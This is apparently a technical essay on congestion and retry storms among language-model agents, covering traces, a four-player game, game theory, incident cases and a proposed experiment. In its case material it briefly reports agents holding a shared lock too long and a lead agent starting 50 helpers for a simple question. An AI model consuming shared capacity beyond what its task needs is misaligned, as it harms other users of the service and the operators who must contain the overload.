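| Scheduler | Hourly task | Daily task | One-time task on the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, within a session | Up to 30 minutes late | Up to 30 minutes late | Up to 90 seconds early |
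| Claude desktop app | A few minutes late | A few minutes late | A few minutes late |
| Qoder and WorkBuddy | Up to 6 minutes late | Up to 15 minutes late | Up to 90 seconds early |

If 200 sessions each have an hourly task set for the full hour, one starts every nine seconds on average under Claude Code's rule and every 1.8 seconds under the 10% rule. If 200 one-time tasks are set for the same hour, about two start each second during the 90 seconds before it. These rates are all far easier to handle than 200 starts in one second, no matter who picked the hour.

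Claude Code makes an exception for tasks that run every five minutes and does not delay them. A run exactly five minutes after the last one would just miss a prompt cache that expires after five minutes, so the program starts each run 15 seconds sooner, which uses less of the user's token allowance. Without the delay, these tasks may still bunch together across sessions.

The desktop app's form rejects schedules that run more than once an hour, but Claude can set shorter intervals when a user asks for them. The app's code still applies the delay.

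### Telling the model's choices from code in a trace

A trace is a time-ordered record of what an agent did. To show whether a repeated request came from the model or from code, it has to include both the model calls and every attempt the library made.

| Pattern in the trace | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| The same request again, with no model call in between and a wait that matches the library's settings | Retry code |
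| A model call, then the same tool with different arguments | The model |
| A model call, then an identical request | The model, often after it received an error |
| Identical requests at regular intervals, continuing after the model's last call | A script or timer, which the model may have started |
| Several tool calls after a single model reply | The model, which asked for them together |

Changed arguments are strong evidence of a model's choice, because retry code normally sends the same request again. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model's calls tend to vary because the model picks its output one token at a time, partly at random, and a few different tokens can change the tool call. Identical arguments don't reliably show whether the model or retry code repeated a call. In tests by Otani and colleagues, Gemini sent identical calls on up to two thirds of the questions,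 and a log of only the tool calls would look the same if a library had resent them.

Timing helps to separate a library's automatic retries from the model's own. OpenAI's Python library makes its first retry after about half a second, while a model has to read the error and write a new call before it can retry. But a retry-after value or a busy queue can also delay a library's retry, so timing alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

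A model call before a repeated request doesn't prove that the model chose to repeat it, either. Harness code may call the model again automatically, for example when it can't read the model's reply, and the trace then shows a new call that no model decided to make. Conversely, an investigator who saw only the regular requests from Ash's scripts would blame code, although a model wrote and started the scripts.

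Lists of common agent faults don't by themselves identify which layer sent the repeated calls. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has one label for repeated steps that change nothing, such as status checks, and another for loops in which an agent alternates between two tools. Both labels describe only the pattern of calls.

The trace should also include the messages that the harness adds to the conversation, because these can change what the model does next. When the model uses the same action twice in a row, the harness in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) adds a message that points this out and instructs the model to read the latest result carefully. *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for genetic data, uses a similar message to make the model stop and summarise. That message appeared 14 times in the recorded runs and ended the loop 12 times. The other two times, the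 model kept going until it reached the harness's limit on calls.

Limits on tool calls and retries hide part of the model's behaviour. Otani and colleagues allowed up to 30 tool calls per question and eight retries after failures. If a run stops at its 30th call, there is no way to tell from the trace how many more calls the model would have made.

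## The same game with retries added, and what the cases show together

A trace can show which layer sent a request, but not what would have happened under a different retry rule. A small game can show that, because we can change the rules while keeping the players' way of deciding fixed. Mori and Johnson's four-player game, in which a resource has room for two, is small enough to solve exactly.

Suppose each player flips a fair coin in every round and goes if it lands heads. At least three players go in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so they overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds. In the original game, everyone who went loses a point when this happens, and the next round starts fresh. A deployed agent whose call fails usually still needs the answer, so it retries the call.

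### Refused players that come back

Suppose a rate limiter admits two players, picking at random if more turn up, and every refused player returns in the next round without flipping. The other players flip as before. Since at most four players turn up and the limiter serves two, the number due back is always 0, 1 or 2. That number alone determines the odds for the next round:

| Players due back | Chance that the limiter refuses nobody | Refuses one | Refuses two |
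|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |

For example, when one player is due to retry, three others each flip a coin. The limiter refuses nobody if at most one of those three goes, which happens in 4 of 8 outcomes.

In the long run, the shares of rounds that start with 0, 1 and 2 players due back settle at values that the table reproduces. If these shares are w₀, w₁ and w₂, then

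w₀ = (11/16) w₀ + (1/2) w₁ + (1/4) w₂
w₁ = (1/4) w₀ + (3/8) w₁ + (1/2) w₂
w₂ = (1/16) w₀ + (1/8) w₁ + (1/4) w₂

The solution is 52/89, 28/89 and 9/89. A round is overloaded exactly when it leaves at least one player to retry, so the players, who still make decisions the same way as before, overload 37 of every 89 rounds, or 41.6%.

Over 89 average rounds, the players send 155 new requests and 46 retries, or about 1.3 attempts per new request. The load stays moderate because a player that is due to retry makes no new request. If every player also flipped for a new request while retrying old ones, new demand would average two per round, exactly the capacity. The backlog would then average about seven requests after 100 rounds and keep growing. Timers that start new tasks while old ones are still retrying have this effect.

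### When an overloaded round serves nobody

Some services do no useful work while overloaded, like the one in the earlier example that answered only requests whose senders had stopped waiting. In the game, if three or four players go, nobody gets served and all of them return. Three returning players are enough to overload the service again, so the overload never ends. The chance of avoiding an overload for ten rounds is (11/16)¹⁰, or 2.4%, so there is a 97.6% chance that the players are stuck by then.

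If the refused players flip again instead of returning automatically, every round is a fresh draw and the overload rate goes back to 31.25%. Flipping again is a crude form of jitter. Other rules for refused players give other results, though every player still decides about new requests with the same coin:

| In an overloaded round, the limiter serves | Refused players | Overloaded rounds in the long run | Players served per round |
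|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Flip again | 31.25% | 1.63 |
| Two | Return until served | 41.6% | 1.74 |
| Two | Leave for good | None, after 1.8 overloads on average | 1.00, with two players left |
| Nobody | Flip again | 31.25% | 1.00 |
| Nobody | Return once, then flip again | 50.2% | 0.75 |
| Nobody | Return until served | 100% | 0 |

The frequency of overload is a poor measure of harm. If the limiter still serves two players during an overload, automatic retries cause more overloads but also get more players served, because retrying players fill places that would otherwise stay empty. If an overloaded round serves nobody, automatic retries end all useful work. Limiting players to one retry prevents a permanent jam, but they still get less done than if they had flipped again.

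Ezaki and colleagues give a formula for how far later attempts can repair a crowded first choice. If n jobs are pending, two servers can take a and b jobs per round, h rounds remain and every agent chooses the first server, the agents leave

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs unfinished that they could have completed. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two and one round left, the loss is two jobs. With two rounds left, it is zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 matched this formula in every group. Retries therefore help when a server refuses the excess cheaply and has capacity to spare later.

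### How much the players' demand still matters

The models that Mori and Johnson tested asked for the resource more often than a coin would. Suppose four independent players go just often enough to reproduce the published overload rates, and the limiter serves two and sends the others back for the next round:

| Players | Overload without returns | Overload with returns |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 31.3% | 41.6% |
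| Demand matched to the smaller models | 53.8% | 69.5% |
| Demand matched to the larger models | 72.5% | 86.5% |

Replacing the smaller models' demand with the larger models' adds 17 to 19 percentage points to overload, and adding retries to either adds 14 to 16. The two effects are about the same size, so neither explains most of the overload under this limiter. If an overloaded round serves nobody and everyone retries, all three kinds of player get stuck, and the difference between the models disappears.

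Lower demand delays that outcome but does not prevent it. If players go only a quarter of the time, the chance of a first overload is 5.1% in each round. The probability that they are stuck is 41% after ten rounds and 99.5% after 100.

These calculations assume that the models keep sending requests at the same rate. Real models receive past attendance figures and might send fewer requests when the resource is crowded, or react to the same figures by crowding in together. Synchrony matters less with retries. If all four players share one coin flip for new requests, they overload the resource in half of the rounds with or without retries, so their disadvantage against independent players falls from about 19 points to 8.

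### What a one-decision game leaves out

A one-decision game omits several things that shape real overloads:

- Returning requests add old load to new load, as they did at GitHub on 17 August.
- A queue holds the excess for later. In the version above where the limiter serves two and the rest return, a queue would serve the players in the same rounds with an average wait of 0.3 rounds, and nobody would need to resend anything.
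- Service time determines how long a request occupies its place. If each request took two rounds instead of one, the resource could finish only one request per round.
- Timeouts let a sender leave while the service keeps working on its request.
- Unequal timing spreads requests out. Four players who arrive at different moments may fit through a limiter that would refuse two of them if they came together.
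- An agent's task takes many calls, and one refusal can waste all the work before it.

Leaving retries out of the game is a more serious limitation than dividing it into rounds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also simulate services in steps, with every program acting once per step, and they still get a retry storm. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, a server's queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had dropped. A researcher could add retries to the game, keep its rounds, and observe the same kind of failure.

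The game also has a single capacity, whereas *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats tokens per minute, repository access, human reviewers' attention and the rate limits of outside services as separate constraints, each with its own saturation point. Relieving one can move the queue to another.

The game also assumes that the resource's quality never falls. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) models a provider that responds to congestion by switching customers to a weaker model. If a share d of its answers fail and a share ρ of dissatisfied users ask again, each task takes 1 / (1 − dρ) attempts on average. In the paper's example, the strong model needs 100 milliseconds per answer and never fails. The weak one needs 60 milliseconds but fails 60% of the time, and 80% of those users ask again. Each task then takes 1.92 attempts and 115 milliseconds, so the weak model uses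 15% more capacity. This is a theoretical example with chosen numbers, but it shows how lower model quality could cause retries that a count of refused calls would miss.

A one-decision game captures the average demand of a group of models, which matters under every limiter in the table except the one that ends in a permanent jam. It also captures whether the models' first requests are correlated, before any retry code has run. If players have information about earlier rounds, the game shows how they respond to feedback, which retry code usually handles crudely or ignores.

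Agents that respond badly to feedback can leave a working server idle instead of overloading it. In tests by Ezaki and colleagues, a server had recovered but its status report was out of date. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried the server in 1,152 decisions made with only the original instructions or a reminder of the rules. After the researchers added 69 words explaining that the server could recover, and presented the report in more detail, 58% of Luna's choices and 99% of Haiku's went to it. A circuit breaker would have sent a test request after a fixed wait without any explanation, so code sometimes handles feedback better than the models do.

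### The cases side by side

The cases differ in what started the trouble, what made it worse and who could stop it.

| Case | Trigger | Amplifier | Who fixed the behaviour | What ended the overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-player game with language models | High demand | None, because nothing returns | The models, under the experimenters' payoffs and prompts | The end of the round |
| Eleven coding agents on one key | Agents started together | None recorded | The developers who started them | Three agents died and eight finished |
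| Andreescu's refused Gemini calls | Probably a shortage of shared capacity | Up to five retries per request | The developer who set the retry rule | Not reported |
| GitHub Actions, 6 August | A deployment that reduced capacity | Runners that kept retrying revoked jobs | GitHub's programmers | Extra capacity, throttling and code fixes |
| Copilot Token Service, 17 August | Slow replies from one endpoint | A retry loop in VS Code | VS Code's programmers | Engineers refused requests, then readmitted them by site |
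| Cursor's twenty agents | Competition for one lock | Agents that kept the lock too long | The models, and the designers who relied on them to release it | New roles for the agents |
| Copilot sessions stuck on failed actions | Broken builds and missing dependencies | Repeated attempts by the model | The model, within the harness's limits | Not reported |

The cases differ most in what happens to a failed request. In the game it disappears, and in HIVEMIND's simulations the agent dies, so its remaining requests are never sent. In both, an overload ends by itself, as it does in the version of the game where refused players leave for good. At GitHub the failed token requests came back at once and in greater numbers, and engineers had to reject them. In the Copilot sessions the model tried something slightly different each time, so the load continued, but each attempt had to wait for a new reply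 from the model.

Cursor's lock caused a different kind of congestion, because agents waiting for a lock send fewer requests. Rejecting some requests, which helped at GitHub, would not have made any agent release the lock sooner.

The two kinds of overload also differ in who can intervene. Whoever runs a shared service can end a retry storm by rejecting requests on arrival, even if the faulty code runs on other people's computers. Overloads caused by a model's choices ended when developers changed the agents' instructions or roles, as Anthropic did when its lead agent started 50 helpers for a simple question. An outside service can limit such an agent's requests but can't make it plan better.

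For large outages of shared services, the retry-driven cases support the claim about code. The support is weaker than it looks from the number of rows, because GitHub's reports are among the few that give causes, and nobody has published a comparable account of many models causing an overload by making the same choice.

### Retry policy as a strategy

A game theorist could object that the fault lies in the strategies the game allows, not in game theory itself. A player could choose a retry policy instead of choosing to go or stay.

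In the version where an overloaded round serves nobody, suppose all four players flip again after a refusal. Each goes half the time and is served on half of those tries, so it waits four rounds on average. If one player returns automatically while the others keep flipping, it waits only two rounds on average. Until it is served, each of the others has a 1/8 chance of being served per round, down from 1/4. Returning automatically never lowers a player's own chance, whichever of the two rules the others follow. But if all four do it, none of them is ever served. Aggressive retry settings can therefore spread even though everyone would be better off without them.

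Fiat, Mansour and Nadav (2007) study a similar game in *Efficient contention resolution protocols for selfish agents*. Several agents each have one message to send over a shared channel. If two or more send in the same time slot, none of the messages gets through. Each agent wants to keep its own delay short and can follow any rule for when to try again. They ask which rules form an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from the rule while the others keep to it.

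The results appear in more detail in the doctoral thesis of Nadav:

- If the rule may depend on how many messages are still waiting but not on the time, the agents send too often in equilibrium. With k messages waiting, each sends with a probability of the order of 1/√k, when about 1/k would suit the group. The delay then grows almost exponentially, roughly like e^√n for n agents. If that formula held exactly, going from 100 agents to 400 would multiply the delay by about 22,000.
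- If the rule may also depend on the time, an equilibrium exists in which all n agents very probably get through in a time proportional to n.
- If agents care only about meeting a common deadline, the outcome flips at a threshold. With slightly more time than the threshold, all agents very probably succeed. With less, none does in any equilibrium.

A deadline can leave every agent blocked. Suppose three agents have two slots left. An agent that holds back in the first slot gains nothing even if another agent gets through, because the two that remain will both send in the last slot and collide. So all three send in both slots and none succeeds, although two could have. Coding agents may face a similar incentive when the service is crowded and their time limit is near.

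Christodoulou, Ligett and Pyrga point out in *Contention Resolution under Selfishness* that the efficient rule breaks down completely if each transmission carries a penalty. Deployed agents often face a penalty for refused calls, since OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests toward the limit. Penalties make aggressive retries less attractive, but as the breakdown of this rule shows, they don't automatically make the outcome efficient.

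*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) examines the same question for TCP. In its "TCP Game", each sender adjusts its congestion control to get as much throughput as it can. The equilibria were reasonably efficient when senders used Reno, an older version of TCP, and routers dropped packets only when their queues were full. They were very inefficient when senders used SACK, an extension that lets receivers report exactly which packets have arrived. A plausible reason is that SACK makes lost packets easier to recover, so the losses an aggressive sender causes slow it down less. If so, helping each client recover from failure can leave the whole group worse off, and libraries that retry smoothly might have the same effect.

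In these games, a strategy is close to a code path, so the players correspond to the people who write harnesses and client libraries. Those people choose once, usually long before an overload. The players in Fiat and colleagues' game, by contrast, watch the channel in every slot and adjust. Nadav describes a closer match, a game by Altman and colleagues in which each player picks a single probability of resending and can't learn from the channel. Its equilibrium also had excessive delays, even under light traffic.

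Two features of deployed agents fit selfish games less well. First, a few companies write much of the retry code. OpenAI and Anthropic publish libraries for their own services, so much of the harm falls on them if those libraries retry too aggressively. A developer who wraps such a library in another retry loop has less reason to hold back, because other customers share the harm. Second, nobody chose the bug in VS Code to gain an advantage. Game theory can explain why someone might prefer aggressive settings, but it doesn't explain a dormant fault. Testing under failure is a better defence against such faults than changing incentives.

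Nadav raises a related doubt about one-shot games with full information, in which each user knows the state of the network and everyone's routes. He considers them more useful for studying a network's long-term behaviour than for designing its protocols, because real users know little about one another and come and go. The same doubt applies to a game that tells each language model the number of players and the capacity.

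### An experiment that crosses models, retry rules and limiters

An experiment could measure how much of an overload comes from each layer by varying all of them in every combination. One possible design has 20 agents, each with a task of ten calls to a simulated service that the researchers run themselves, so that they know its capacity and can record every attempt:

- The agents run on one of three language models, or are scripts that make the same calls without a model.
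- After a failure, the harness does not retry, waits two seconds, uses full jitter with a retry budget, or passes the error to the agent at once. A script would then follow a fixed rule, such as trying once more.
- The service refuses excess calls cheaply, counts refused calls against the limit as well, or queues every call and keeps working on those whose senders have left.

That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. The service would stop for three seconds during each run, and the main measurement would be how long useful work takes to return to normal. With 20 runs per combination, the agents would make 192,000 planned calls, 144,000 of them with a language model. The language-model calls would number a little over twice the 64,302 decisions that Ezaki and colleagues collected, so the experiment is large but feasible.

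If the strong claim about code is right, recovery time should depend mainly on the retry rule and the service, and the scripts should recover about as slowly as the models. The case that the models are a cause would be stronger if recovery times differed widely between models under the same code, or if passing errors to the models produced as much extra load as the retry rules do. The four-player game suggests that the answer will depend on the service, so an experiment with a single limiter could support either view.

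The researchers would have to keep the model provider's own rate limits from affecting the results. In *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), which studies when agents intervene in public forums, running more than four Claude processes at a time triggered rate limits. The software recorded these errors as agents not responding, and the apparent error rate was 82% in some parts of the experiment. With one or two processes at a time, it fell below 2%. Had the paper's researchers missed this, they could have mistaken congestion for a decision by the model.

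Retry code can also affect experiments that don't study it. The negotiation games in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) allowed up to ten retries for rate-limit errors. When a model used them all up, a simple rule chose its move, so a published move in such a game isn't always the model's decision. The rule was used 20 times in the data, always for a model outside the main comparison, so the effect on the results was small.

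Repeating the experiment on several days would also matter. When Ezaki and colleagues ran identical prompts on different occasions, the share of Luna's requests that went to the recovered server ranged from 27% to 52%. A difference between two models tested on different days could therefore come from ordinary variation in one of them.

No published study appears to have run the full experiment. Several have varied part of it:

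| Study | Models | Retry rule | Limiter | Shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson | Several | None | Capacity of one or two | Yes |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Five | Each model decides | One type, with different capacities | Yes |
| Agyemang and colleagues | None in the main tests | Central retry on or off | One type, with different rates | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, on timeouts | Several | Each model decides | None | No |
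| *Verified Tool Calls* | One | Several | None | No |
| AgentCheck | Five agents | Retry code on or off | None | No |

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) presents a testing tool that records an agent's tool calls and replays them with one of 12 kinds of fault. For the weakest of five agents, adding retry code raised success on timeout faults from as little as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date information, that agent succeeded in three or four cases out of ten, with or without the retry code. Each agent ran alone, so its retries couldn't take capacity from anyone else. Tests like this make retries look better than they would on a crowded service.

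The work of Ezaki and colleagues comes closest to the full experiment because refused jobs return to shared servers. However, the model decides whether and where to try again, and the servers never queue the excess. It would be a small change to their simulator to add a version in which ordinary code resends refused jobs, and this would show how much of the crowding at the recovered server depends on the models choosing again.
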